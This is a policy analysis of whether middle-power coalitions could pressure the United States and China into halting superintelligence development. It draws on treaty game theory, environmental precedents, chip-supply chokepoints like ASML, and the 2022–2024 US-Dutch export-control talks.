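A great power would have to accept the coalition's limits itself, then hope that the embargo stopped its rival in time. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

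A government deciding whether to join can compare the expected value of joining with that of racing. Suppose a halt that both great powers keep is worth 1 to the government, and losing the race or losing control of AI is worth 0. If p is the chance that the enlarged coalition stops the rival in time, joining is worth p. If w is the government's chance of winning the race safely and v is the value it puts on winning, racing is worth w × v. The government should join only if p is greater than w × v. If it values winning at 1.5 and gives itself a 40% chance of a safe win, p must be above 60%. If it gives itself only a 10% chance, p must be above 15%.

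Persuading leaders that the race is dangerous could therefore do as much as an embargo. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions that tempt the United States to race also make the race extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing towards it increases the risk of war between the great powers and of losing control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint if it can count on the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also uses game theory to question whether a pause is against a state's interests. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), by ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, goes further and says that no country has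 an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

China seems more likely than the United States to join. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a halt would end a race that China is losing. But China might object if the halt preserved that gap. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not agree to a deal that puts it permanently in second place. The other members would also have to accept China as a partner, which would mean helping Beijing isolate the United States. Most of the likely founders are allies that the United States defends, and Japan and South Korea host tens of thousands of American troops.

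The United States has less to gain from joining. It already limits China's access to advanced chips, with Dutch and Japanese help, and does not have to restrain its own companies in return. Joining would tighten the embargo, but the United States would have to give up its lead. Salib also wants to use trade to bring about a deal, but in his plan the United States threatens to throttle trade with China.

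The great powers can also negotiate without the coalition. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Trump said on 20 November 2026, the day after meeting Xi Jinping, that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's record of the meeting adds little detail. The same week, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal published a warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, though it did not call for a slowdown. None of this amounts to a halt, but if both governments do become frightened, a direct deal would be simpler for them than joining an embargo against each other. The coalition would matter most if only one became frightened.

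### Objections and replies

On the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that leaders who believe superintelligence is two to five years away will absorb enormous economic costs for a chance at a decisive advantage. Amadori called the objection reasonable and said it was why the plan includes more extreme measures, such as the right of self-defence. He wrote that he would be surprised if the coalition formed so quickly that it never had to use its penalties. If things went badly, he hoped economic measures would slow the great powers' AI programmes and give middle powers time to take military deterrence more seriously. He thought such deterrence had a good chance of working.

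That reply is hard to reconcile with the group's earlier judgement that nuclear red lines would be shaky. Economic pressure has a timing problem too. If *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* is right, the great powers need only a handful of years to replace foreign suppliers, so an embargo does the most good when superintelligence is close. But that is also when leaders would accept the most harm to defy it. The group itself says that even complete economic isolation may fail once a great power believes superintelligence is within reach. Its best hope is a coalition that forms before then, when most of the governments the coalition needs are also unconvinced that superintelligence is near.

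The reader also pointed out that the plan assumes members will absorb retaliation together, but Washington can pressure them one at a time and make early defection attractive. In a mild example, a draft US letter says that members of Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain group, cannot also belong to similar initiatives with conflicting expectations, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

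Amadori conceded the point and said the authors had not had time to address it in the first version. He suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect, but put more weight on leaders' convictions. He argued that a government would be hard to tempt if its leaders thought even the best outcome of superintelligence was the effective end of their country under American domination. He thought awareness campaigns could help, because most people do not know that AI companies are trying to build superintelligence and would dislike it if they did. This is a fair answer about leaders who are already convinced, but an embargo might have to survive several elections that replace them.

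Heavy penalties for defection would also make governments more reluctant to sign. Leicht says the plan demands full commitment, offers no way out and greatly rewards defection, and he calls it "an outright impossible sell" to such a politically mixed group. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* partly supports him, arguing that states probably prefer agreements with a plausible way out, and are more likely to violate one that takes too much of their sovereignty. For a treaty that includes China and the NATO countries, it recommends that a member give four months' notice before leaving. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so the notice is meant to give members time to respond if a non-party starts to catch up.

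In a middle-power coalition, the same exit would let Washington bargain with members to leave. One compromise would let members leave after giving notice in ordinary times, but not while joint penalties were in force. A government could then plan an exit, but could not leave in return for concessions during a confrontation.

Leicht's deeper complaint is that, under the plan, middle powers would use scarce leverage for a global mission and sacrifice their national interests. The authors would answer that survival and sovereignty are national interests. The two sides mainly disagree about whether superintelligence is coming and how much power it would bring. If AI progress levels off, members will have given up useful technology and angered their protector for a smaller benefit. Leicht accepts that states in the semiconductor supply chain have real leverage. He thinks using it would be economically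 suicidal, but that they might do so if the next few years went badly enough.

### A draft that starts with Washington and Beijing

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, seeks a similar halt but starts with the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone whose chips exceed the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, because developers could otherwise make AI more capable without larger training runs.

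These limits would reach well beyond the American and Chinese leaders. The ban on training starts at about a hundredth of the computing power that Schwab and colleagues use to define the frontier. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about four times the permitted amount. A middle-power coalition that adopted the same limits would probably stop Mistral and Cohere from training new flagship models. France and Canada would then give up some of their own industry as well as American services.

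MIRI expects a coalition that includes both the United States and China to attract nearly all other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by using sanctions where necessary. Other states with significant power or special leverage over AI could later join the two countries on the Executive Council, but MIRI wants to limit how many governments must agree to a change. The Netherlands or South Korea might get a seat, but neither is guaranteed one.

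This design also allows force. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the draft acknowledges a right to conduct narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods fail. The legal difficulty under Article 51 is much the same. The clause would matter more in practice because the enforcers would be the two strongest military powers in AI, each able to veto any Security Council condemnation.

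The designs also differ over deterrence. The middle-power plan assumes that rising penalties can persuade a great power to stop, at least if they start early. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) imagines a world in which either the United States or China is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other has serious doubts about building it, but some companies and other powerful actors still want to go ahead. The essay argues that threats will not stop people who believe they can win, so a coalition must make superintelligence impossible to build. It compares such a coalition to wartime alliances between enemies, such as Churchill's with the Soviet Union. Those allies were fighting armies that had already attacked, but the essay acknowledges that AI is a less clear and less external threat, and expects it to become clearer with time.

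MIRI's approach therefore requires the governments of the United States and China to become convinced, and MIRI acknowledges in its draft that the political will does not yet exist. The middle-power plan requires dozens of governments to become convinced enough to confront those two. MIRI's approach has the advantage that Washington and Beijing could halt most frontier development on their own, while middle powers can at least begin without waiting for either of them.

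MIRI's reasoning also suggests a more modest use for early signatures. The draft estimates that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A halt by both great powers, without global enforcement, would probably last a couple of years before the next closest developer overtook them. That developer might well be French, British, Canadian or Korean. If those countries had already agreed to stop whenever the great powers did, the United States and China would have one less reason to refuse, and the early signatures would be useful even without an embargo.

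## When a small coalition grows and when it stalls

The 2025 middle-power proposal assumes that a coalition becomes more attractive to outsiders as it grows. Economists who model environmental treaties usually find the opposite, because each new member reduces pollution further and outsiders can free ride, enjoying the cleaner air without cutting their own pollution. Limits on advanced AI would create the same temptation if they also protected states that had not signed.

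No court can force a state to join a treaty, so the economist Scott Barrett asked which treaties could survive on self-interest alone in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). Carraro and Siniscalco asked much the same question in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*. In this theory, a coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

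### Why four states act and sixteen watch

In a simple model with twenty identical states, each state that restrains itself loses an amount c and gives every state, itself included, a benefit b. Because c is larger than b, no state restrains itself alone. If c is 10 and b is 3, a state acting alone would lose 10 and gain 3, but if all twenty acted, each would lose 10 and gain 60.

If k states form a coalition and decide together, each member's net gain is bk − c, so restraint is worthwhile for the group only if k is at least c/b. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) proves that the coalition stops growing at the smallest whole number of members at or above c/b. If c/b is itself a whole number, Barrett requires one more member, because at c/b members only break even. Here c/b is about 3.3, so the stable coalition has four members.

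| Members | Net gain to each member | Gain to each outsider | Outsider's gain after a penalty of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 8 |
| 20 | 50 | no outsiders | no outsiders |

If one of the four states left the coalition, the other three would lose by continuing, so they would stop, and the state that left would lose its gain of 2. A fifth state doesn't join because it gains 12 by staying out and only 5 by joining. The twenty states together gain 200, which is 20% of the 1,000 they would gain if all of them acted.

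The result gets worse as cooperation becomes more valuable. If b rises to 6, two members are enough to make restraint worthwhile, and the coalition stops at two even though universal restraint would be worth 110 to each state. If b falls to 0.6, the stable coalition has seventeen members, but each gains only 0.2. A treaty with many signatories can therefore be one that requires very little of them.

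Real governments deal with one another for decades, so they could threaten to abandon restraint if one state defects. But carrying out that threat would also hurt them, and they could agree to drop it. When Barrett allows for this renegotiation, the largest group that can sustain full cooperation in this example is again four states.

A high activation threshold may not prevent free-riding if members can later waive it. Suppose the treaty takes effect only with ten members. The tenth state gains 20 if it joins and nothing if the treaty fails. But if it refuses, the other nine can still gain 17 each by going ahead without it, and it then gains 27 as an outsider. It has little reason to believe that they will give up. Drafters could make the threshold impossible to change, as those of the nuclear test-ban treaty did, but then a state that still refuses leaves everyone with nothing. Letting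 members proceed by a two-thirds vote protects them against such a state, but also makes refusing less risky.

Members could also pay others to join. In the example, a fifth state needs 7 to cover its loss from joining. Its restraint is worth 3 to each of the four founders, or 12 in total, so they can afford the payment. But each founder would then do better by leaving, because the remaining four would still find restraint worthwhile and the one that left would gain 12. In the 1993 journal version of their paper, Carraro and Siniscalco found that payments can enlarge a coalition, even to include every country, but only if some states can commit to staying.

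These small numbers depend on assumptions about costs. In a common version of the model, at most three countries take part (Harstad 2024, *On International Cooperation*). *Participation Games and international environmental agreements* (Karp and Simon 2012) shows that stable coalitions can be of any size under other plausible cost curves, such as those where countries can switch between several technologies. It also notes that laboratory experiments moderately support the prediction of low participation in the simplest game. These models can be used to explain why coalitions tend to stall, but not to forecast how many governments would sign an AI agreement.

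### Raising the price of staying out

Suppose members impose a penalty p on every outsider. A state that joins gives up c, gains b from its own restraint and avoids p. Joining is therefore at least as good as staying out once p reaches c − b, which is 7 in the example. The last column of the table shows the effect of a penalty of that size. With four members, an outsider gets 5, the same as it would get as the fifth member.

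A fixed penalty is unrealistic, because four small economies cannot hurt an outsider as much as fourteen can. If each member inflicts a loss of 0.5 on an outsider, the penalty reaches 7 only when the coalition has fourteen members. Until then outsiders prefer to stay out, but once it reaches that size the remaining six have reason to join.

This gives the activation threshold a more promising use. In *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (1997), Barrett found that a credible threat of trade sanctions may sustain full cooperation if the treaty also sets a minimum number of members. In the example, drafters would set that number at fourteen. The first thirteen signatories would risk little while they waited, and once a fourteenth signed, a penalty large enough to bring in the others would take effect. If everyone expects this, all states join and nobody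 has to restrict trade. The 20% thresholds in the 2025 proposal would work this way only if a coalition of that size could hurt the great powers enough to make them join.

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, modeled a similar design with realistic numbers. Members of his proposed club set a minimum domestic carbon price, through a tax or tradable permits, and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. His model divides the world into fifteen regions and tests four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a ton of carbon dioxide, with tariffs from zero to 10%.

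No region joins without a tariff. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, a 3% tariff is enough to capture all the potential gains from cooperation, and at $50 a 5% tariff captures nearly all of them. At $100, even a 10% tariff does not bring everyone in. With middling tariffs, the global average carbon price is lower under the $100 target than under the $50 one, because most countries would rather pay the penalty than meet the higher target.

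Nordhaus calculates what the United States would gain or lose by joining after the other rich countries have joined at $25. Without a tariff on nonmembers, joining costs it $8.2 billion a year. With a 4% tariff, it gains $44.1 billion by joining. Only $15.6 billion of that $52.3 billion difference comes from avoiding the tariff. The other $36.7 billion comes from charging the tariff on imports from countries still outside. A large importer can profit from a small tariff because foreign sellers cut their prices to keep selling to it.

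The model also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus would amend trade law to forbid retaliation, but the countries facing the tariff would have to accept the amendment. An American government that refused to join the club could impose tariffs of its own.

The failure at $100 suggests that a complete halt may be too demanding for the first AI agreement. Harstad's survey likewise finds that shallow agreements can attract more members. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett suggested that governments address climate change through separate but linked agreements on individual gases, partly because strong trade restrictions might lack credibility and legitimacy. A two-tier AI agreement would apply the same idea.

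### Ozone and chemical weapons

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and it banned parties from trading them with non-parties. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, called this use of trade restrictions novel and counted 163 ratifications by 1997. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* explains why outsiders believed the threat of a trade ban. If some countries stopped making the chemicals, production could shift to countries outside the treaty and undo the benefit. The parties therefore wanted the ban to protect themselves as well as to punish outsiders. They also threatened to restrict products made with the chemicals, but never needed to. Hinting at trade restrictions also worked when Russia later warned that it might break its obligations.

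The Protocol had an easier task than an AI coalition would. Barrett calculates that industrial countries gained so much from banning the chemicals, relative to the cost, that each would have wanted a ban even if no other country had one. Payments helped to bring in poorer countries. The United States was among the treaty's leading supporters from the start, so the trade measures completed a coalition that already included a great power. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that countries that liberalised trade tended to ratify the Protocol's amendments faster, though this does not prove that trade policy was the cause.

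The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer parallel because it could take effect without the great powers. It needed 65 ratifications from any states and got them in October 1996 without the United States, Russia or China, which set the starting date at 29 April 1997. From then on, parties could trade the most dangerous listed chemicals only with one another. Three years later the same rule would apply to a second list, which includes chemicals with ordinary industrial uses. To export a third list of widely traded chemicals to a non-party, sellers need only a certificate from its government stating how the buyer will use them.

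American chemical companies lobbied the US Senate to approve the convention, warning that staying out could cost them up to $600 million a year in sales. The Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April, and the United States and China both ratified the next day. The approaching deadline and the trade rules gave supporters a strong argument, but the US government had helped to negotiate the convention and had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, so it had little left to give up. Trade rules have had less effect on governments with stronger security motives, such as Egypt, Israel and North Korea, which have stayed outside the convention for decades.

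### Putting AI into the model

The twenty states in the example were identical, but real states differ enormously in AI. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) describes Pavlova and de Zeeuw's finding that when countries differ, large stable coalitions tend to consist of countries that contribute little. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018) found that stable coalitions are no larger when countries differ in how much pollution harms them. An AI coalition without the United States and China would also contribute little, because it would leave out most of the world's AI computing power.

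Most middle powers, including Canada and the Netherlands, have never done frontier training. They would therefore give up little in a halt, but they also cannot threaten to resume training if another member leaves. That threat held the four states in the example together, because each knew the others would resume the harmful activity if it left.

Middle powers would have to apply pressure through trade instead, and their main costs would come from doing so. Nordhaus's tariff can benefit the countries that charge it, but a ban on American AI services would hurt the coalition's own members. They would be tempted to drop the ban, and the US government would know that.

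AI work can also move to countries that haven't joined. A company that faces limits in one country can rent computing power in another or send its researchers there. Suppose half the restrained work reappears outside the coalition. Each state's restraint then brings a benefit of 1.5 instead of 3, but the state still gives up 10, so a coalition needs seven members before restraint is worthwhile. If nine-tenths of the work moved, even nineteen members would lose by restraining themselves, and only a coalition of all twenty would succeed.

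Nobody knows which of these cases is more realistic, because no government has yet halted frontier training. Researchers and the files of a trained model can cross a border in a day. Large data centres are harder to move, though a company may already have access to one abroad.

The ozone treaty dealt with relocation by banning trade with non-parties, which would work less well for AI. A chemical factory that moved to a non-party still had to sell its product, and the ban cut it off from most buyers. An AI developer can use its strongest model inside the company, for example to do further AI research, and may create danger without exporting anything. An import ban would reduce the developer's income but would not protect coalition members from what it built.

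If the United States and China ever halted training, middle powers could make the halt more valuable to both by promising not to host training that would otherwise relocate. In the example, this promise would raise the benefit of each state's restraint from 1.5 back towards 3.

The greatest difficulty is making the penalty large enough. A great power that leaves the race gives up the prize it hoped to win. If its government values that prize at 1,000, the penalty for staying in must also be close to 1,000. In Nordhaus's example, a 4% tariff from the other rich countries costs the United States $15.6 billion a year in 2011 prices. That is a small fraction of what American companies already spend on data centres, so such a tariff seems unlikely to change the country's course. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states can change the relative payoffs when a government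 thinks its survival is at stake.

### Would each side stop if the other did?

Penalties may matter less if the great powers would be willing to stop together. Whether they are depends on what each would do if it knew its rival had stopped. The table shows one side's payoffs in two possible games. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| Game | This side's choice | Rival stops | Rival races |
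|---|---|---|---|
| Each would stop if the other did | Stop | 4 | 0 |
| | Race | 3 | 1 |
| Each prefers to race regardless | Stop | 3 | 0 |
| | Race | 4 | 1 |

The upper game is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. If q is the chance that the rival stops, stopping is worth 4q and racing is worth 1 + 2q, so a government should stop once it thinks q is at least one half. In the lower game, a prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 1 more than stopping whatever the rival does, so a government does better by racing even if it is certain the rival will stop.

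*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models when great powers would race to superintelligence and when they would stop. It assumes that racing brings a 15% chance of losing control of the superintelligence, and it expresses the harm from that disaster as a multiple of the value of a safe victory. For two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race where a small advantage in speed matters a lot, the model's formulas imply that each would race whatever the other did if the multiple were below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, each would stop if the other did. Above 8.9, each would stop even if the other raced. If luck plays a larger part in who wins, the lower boundary falls to about 0.8, because cutting corners on safety gives less of an advantage.

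In the model, a gap between the rivals makes agreement harder. If the leader would win 73% of the time when both behave alike, it would join a mutual halt once the harm from a disaster reached about 0.4 on the model's scale. The laggard would hold out until the harm reached 2.8, because a pause by the leader gives it a chance to overtake. That counts against the idea that China would be easier to persuade because it is behind. Inspections that ruled out secret progress would weaken the temptation to overtake. The model contains no middle powers, and its creators expect that more racers would leave less room for a halt.

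Whether a small coalition grows depends in practice on how much harm leaders believe a disaster would do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a race is dangerous even for its winner, and that leading nations will have strong reasons to cooperate once they understand this. That may be right, but governments can see the same warnings and still disagree about how likely a disaster is.

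Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race between two companies over time. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Both companies race when the risk of disaster is low, and slow down to let safety work catch up when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain the longer a company can hide its progress, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier, but does not rule out a race.

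If the great powers would each stop when the other did, a first coalition can help even without much leverage. It can train inspectors whom both sides might accept, agree on what counts as a forbidden training run, and refuse to host work that either country has stopped. Each of these steps could raise a government's estimate of q. In the table's upper game, raising it from 40% to 60% is enough to change the decision. An early embargo could lower that estimate if it convinced one great power that the coalition was working for the other.

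If each government prefers to race whatever the other does, all it learns from better inspections is that its rival has stopped and that it can now win. The coalition would have to change the payoffs. In the table, a penalty of more than 1 on whoever races would be enough, but that 1 represents the extra value of winning the race, which may be larger than any trade loss the members could cause. Evidence might do more than penalties, because public testers could show leaders that the models are harder to control than they thought. That would raise the expected harm from a disaster and could turn the lower game into the upper one. If that failed too, the coalition could only try to slow the racers by withholding something they need.

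## What control of chip-making equipment can and cannot do

The United States and China both depend on chips and equipment that other countries make. A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that one or a few suppliers control and that buyers cannot easily replace. Chip-making has many, and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* counts more than fifty points where a single region holds over 65% of the world market. The most famous chokepoint belongs to the Dutch company ASML. According to Dylan in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, an interview study by a former policy lead at the UK AI Security Institute, former British prime minister Rishi Sunak has suggested an "ASML strategy" of occupying chokepoints. But stopping ASML's sales would take a long time to affect AI, and the US government also has leverage over the company.

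### From one machine to a data centre

Chip factories use lithography machines to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The machine projects the pattern with light onto a coating of photoresist, a chemical that hardens or softens where the light falls. The factory washes away the soft parts, etches the silicon underneath and repeats the process for the next layer. Finer patterns need light with a shorter wavelength. ASML and Nikon of Japan both sell deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which use a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Only ASML sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use 13.5 nanometres.

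Making the best AI chips requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. A factory can partly make up for not having them by using deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines to print the same layer several times. *Beyond ASML* (Yadav and Advani, 2026) notes that this takes longer, costs more and causes more defects. Because of this workaround, the US government has tried to keep advanced DUV machines out of China as well as EUV ones.

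ASML cannot finish its most important product, the EUV machine, without two German suppliers and an American factory. The machine makes EUV light by firing a laser at droplets of tin 50,000 times a second, heating them to about 220,000 degrees Celsius. Air and glass would absorb the light, so mirrors guide it through a vacuum. Only Zeiss, a German company, makes those mirrors. Trumpf, also German, makes the laser, and Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, builds the light source from more than 450,000 parts.

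ASML produces about 70 EUV machines a year. A customer typically waits a year or more for one, and engineers then spend months installing and tuning it. At TSMC in Taiwan, a wafer spends roughly three or four months in the factory. The chips must then be packaged with high-bandwidth memory and assembled into servers. Two years is a reasonable guess for the time between ordering a machine and running AI on chips made with it.

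The effect of a cut-off therefore depends on where in the supply chain it happens. The timings below are rough judgements, because no government has tried cutting off the whole AI industry.

| Country | What its companies supply | When a cut-off would reduce the supply of new AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Mirrors and lasers for EUV machines | After ASML had used up its spare parts, plus the delay for new machines |
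| Netherlands | New EUV machines | A year or more |
| Netherlands | Servicing of machines already sold | Probably weeks to months, as machines failed |
| Japan | Photoresist and other materials | Months, once factories had used up their stocks |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Weeks to months |
| Taiwan | Fabrication of the chips | Weeks to months |

Withholding servicing is the only way the Netherlands can restrict machines that customers already own. ASML's engineers service the machines inside its customers' factories. Dylan gives the example of replacing the wiring around the nozzle in the light source, a job that nobody can automate and that engineers learn only by doing it. A factory that lost this help would keep running at first, but its output would fall as faults accumulated. How fast it would fall is uncertain, because a large chipmaker has its own spare parts and skilled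 staff.

### What stops and what keeps running

If ASML stopped selling machines, chip factories would find it harder to expand but could keep printing chips with the machines they have. If TSMC stopped selling chips, data centres would stop growing but could keep using those they have. No supplier can switch off AI systems that are already running, and companies could still train new models on the processors they own. *The Closing Window* says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors, while a few are enough to run it afterwards.

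Progress would also continue through better algorithms, which let developers get the same result from less computing power. Suppose that computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold. Effective computing power, the product of the two, then grows 15-fold a year. If no new chips arrived, better algorithms alone would take about 18 months to deliver the gain that would otherwise take 12 (ln 15 / ln 6 ≈ 1.5 years).

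| What happens | Time to a 15-fold gain |
|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms keep improving as before | 12 months |
| ASML sells no more machines and chip output stays at its present level | 13 months |
| No new chips, algorithms still improve sixfold a year | 18 months |
| No new chips, algorithms improve only threefold a year | 30 months |

The second row suggests that AI computing power would keep growing quickly at first if the Netherlands cut off supplies of chip-making machines. If the world's stock of AI computing power has been growing 2.5-fold a year, and no chips have worn out, factories are now adding to it at an annual rate of about 92% of the current stock. Even if output stayed flat, the stock would almost double in the first year. The cut-off would have a larger effect later, leaving computing power after three years at 3.7 times its present level instead of 15.6 times. These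 figures probably overstate the effect, because designers can improve chips without new machines and factories would already have machines waiting to be installed.

The last row matters because algorithmic research needs computing power. Researchers find better methods partly by training many experimental models, and with a fixed number of chips they could not keep adding experiments. If their progress slowed from sixfold to threefold a year, a cut-off would be far more effective. Nobody knows how much progress would slow, or whether AI systems that do research would make up the difference.

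Even the present rate is uncertain. *The Closing Window* cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Without new chips, a year's ordinary progress would take about 22 months if the rate is threefold and about 15 months if it is sixtyfold.

The calculation also assumes that the supply of chips stops everywhere at once, that nobody has a stockpile, that existing chips keep working and that companies keep using them in the same way. The last assumption is doubtful. A company that uses a fifth of its chips for training could switch the rest from serving customers to training. It would lose its income but have five times as much computing power for training, equal to about 21 months of normal growth. A company that believed it was close to superintelligence might accept the loss of income.

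A short cut-off achieves particularly little. A year with no new chips would delay AI by four months, because the sixfold improvement in algorithms would still take developers as far as they would otherwise have got in eight months. During that year, the suppliers would lose sales and face retaliation.

### The US-Dutch talks of 2022 to 2024

The Dutch government has already had to bargain with the United States over ASML, though about sales to China rather than limits on AI. In November 2022 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said that the United States could not simply impose export rules on her country, because the Americans needed the Dutch too. Dylan interviewed senior former officials from both governments to test that claim.

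Dylan chose ASML because if any chokepoint gives a middle power leverage, this one should, so a negative result would count against weaker chokepoints too. He sorted the officials' answers by theme, including their reasons for not putting more pressure on the Dutch. The published account is a preview of a longer paper and doesn't give the number of interviews, so when it reports that nobody mentioned a particular motive, readers can't tell whether that means none of five people or none of thirty.

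The Dutch had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, so the argument was about DUV immersion machines. Each side's rules distinguish between these machines by overlay, a measure of how far each new layer is out of line with the one below.

| Date | United States | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls 11 types of American chip-making equipment, then urges allies to follow | |
| January 2023 | Reaches an unpublished deal with the Dutch on DUV immersion machines | Agrees to limit exports to China |
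| June 2023 | | Requires licences for the most precise machines, with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less |
| September 2023 | | Grants licences that let ASML keep shipping until January 2024 |
| October 2023 | Claims control over less precise machines, with an overlay of up to 2.4 nm, if they are for advanced chip production | |
| January 2024 | | Revokes licences for two of the most precise models |
| September 2024 | | Adopts its own licence rule for the less precise machines, which ends the American claim |
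| December 2024 | Controls ASML machines that other countries re-export | |

The United States relied heavily on two legal tools. US export law normally doesn't cover a foreign product with only a small share of American content. The October 2023 rule cut that allowance to zero for the less precise machines, so a single American component was enough to bring a machine under US control. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to foreign goods made with American technology or software, even if they contain no American parts. The US government held this rule back during the talks, then applied it to re-exports in December 2024.

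ASML sold as much as it could before the restrictions took full effect. It reportedly shipped 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's total sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. Its share of ASML's DUV immersion sales rose from 26% to 45% over the same period and reached 70% in 2024.

American officials were angry, and in November 2023 Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, confronted ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink. The Dutch government had not expected such large sales either, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte reportedly reprimanded Wennink personally. The licences were revoked in January.

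Dylan's interviewees mostly agreed that the Dutch would not have restricted these machines on the same timetable without American pressure. Several American officials regretted not pushing harder. One described the foreign direct product rule as a "pistol on the table", and another said it would have been very easy to use. US officials held back mainly because the Biden administration had promised to repair alliances and preferred voluntary cooperation. Some also feared that allies would respond by designing American components out of their products. No former US official cited the risk of Dutch retaliation as a reason for waiting.

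### What the Dutch won

The negotiations still gave the Dutch some of what they wanted. The American controls of October 2022 hurt American companies first, especially Lam Research. They also addressed an old Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition tools were helping Chinese factories manage without EUV. Alan Estevez, the US official in charge of export controls, publicly called the measures a down payment to show allies that the United States had "skin in the game".

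The Dutch also got time. Their rules came five months after the January deal, and the licences of September 2023 gave ASML a few more months. The zero allowance for American content was unwelcome in principle, but it let the Dutch government tell China that the United States had forced it to act.

Dylan thinks these gains are smaller than they first appear. The United States would not have imposed the October controls unless it also expected them to slow Chinese chip production. The two governments had agreed on the whole timetable in January, so the delay was part of the plan. The licences did not last once the Americans learned how much ASML was shipping.

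That argument is persuasive on the main point, since the United States got the restrictions it wanted, but the Dutch gains still mattered. ASML made a great deal of money from a year of heavy sales to China, and the United States bore some of the cost of its own policy. Interviewees partly credited these gains to a small team of Dutch officials who could match the Americans on technical detail, Rutte's personal attention, and the government's close contact with ASML. Other middle powers could develop these advantages without controlling a chokepoint.

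The evidence about retaliation also has limits. Former officials who now wish they had been tougher may prefer to remember their restraint as a choice. The Dutch apparently never threatened to withhold EUV machines from American companies, so the talks show that having ASML was not enough to create a credible threat, but not how Washington would have reacted to one.

### The American share in a Dutch machine

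The US government's hold over ASML goes back to the origins of EUV. In 1996 Congress cut the Department of Energy's funding for EUV research, and Intel organised a consortium to continue the work. In 1999 the consortium merged with a European group founded by ASML and Zeiss. Trade tensions kept out Nikon and Canon, so ASML became the only lithography company with access to the American patents when it bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, in 2001.

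ASML still makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. It relies on light sources from San Diego, inspection tools developed in San Jose, and chips designed with American software. Yadav and Advani say this gives the United States a "regulatory veto" over Dutch exports. If the Dutch stopped deliveries to the United States, Washington could stop ASML from building machines for anyone. Dylan calls this mutually assured destruction at best, even without American retaliation in finance or defence.

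Dylan concludes that a middle power has meaningful leverage only under three conditions:

- **No easy substitute.** It controls something that the leading powers cannot easily replace.
- **Unequal cost.** Losing access costs the leading power more than it costs the middle power.
- **Endurance.** The middle power can withstand escalation, in the same industry or elsewhere, for as long as it needs to.

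The Netherlands meets only the condition on substitutes, since the United States could not replace ASML. Cutting off supply would devastate the company, and the Dutch depend on the United States for too much else to risk it.

These are conditions for winning a confrontation, and a middle power may get smaller concessions without meeting them all, as the Dutch did. But a coalition that wants American companies to stop training frontier models would probably need all three, because that is a far more valuable concession than a delay in Dutch export rules.

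### The MATCH Act

The concessions of 2023 depended on American officials choosing to be patient. A bill before Congress in December 2026 would take away much of that choice. The US Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), introduced by two Republicans and two Democrats in April, would give allies that make chip equipment 150 days to match American controls on China. US agencies could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally was taking concrete steps to comply. If the ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on the ally's equipment.

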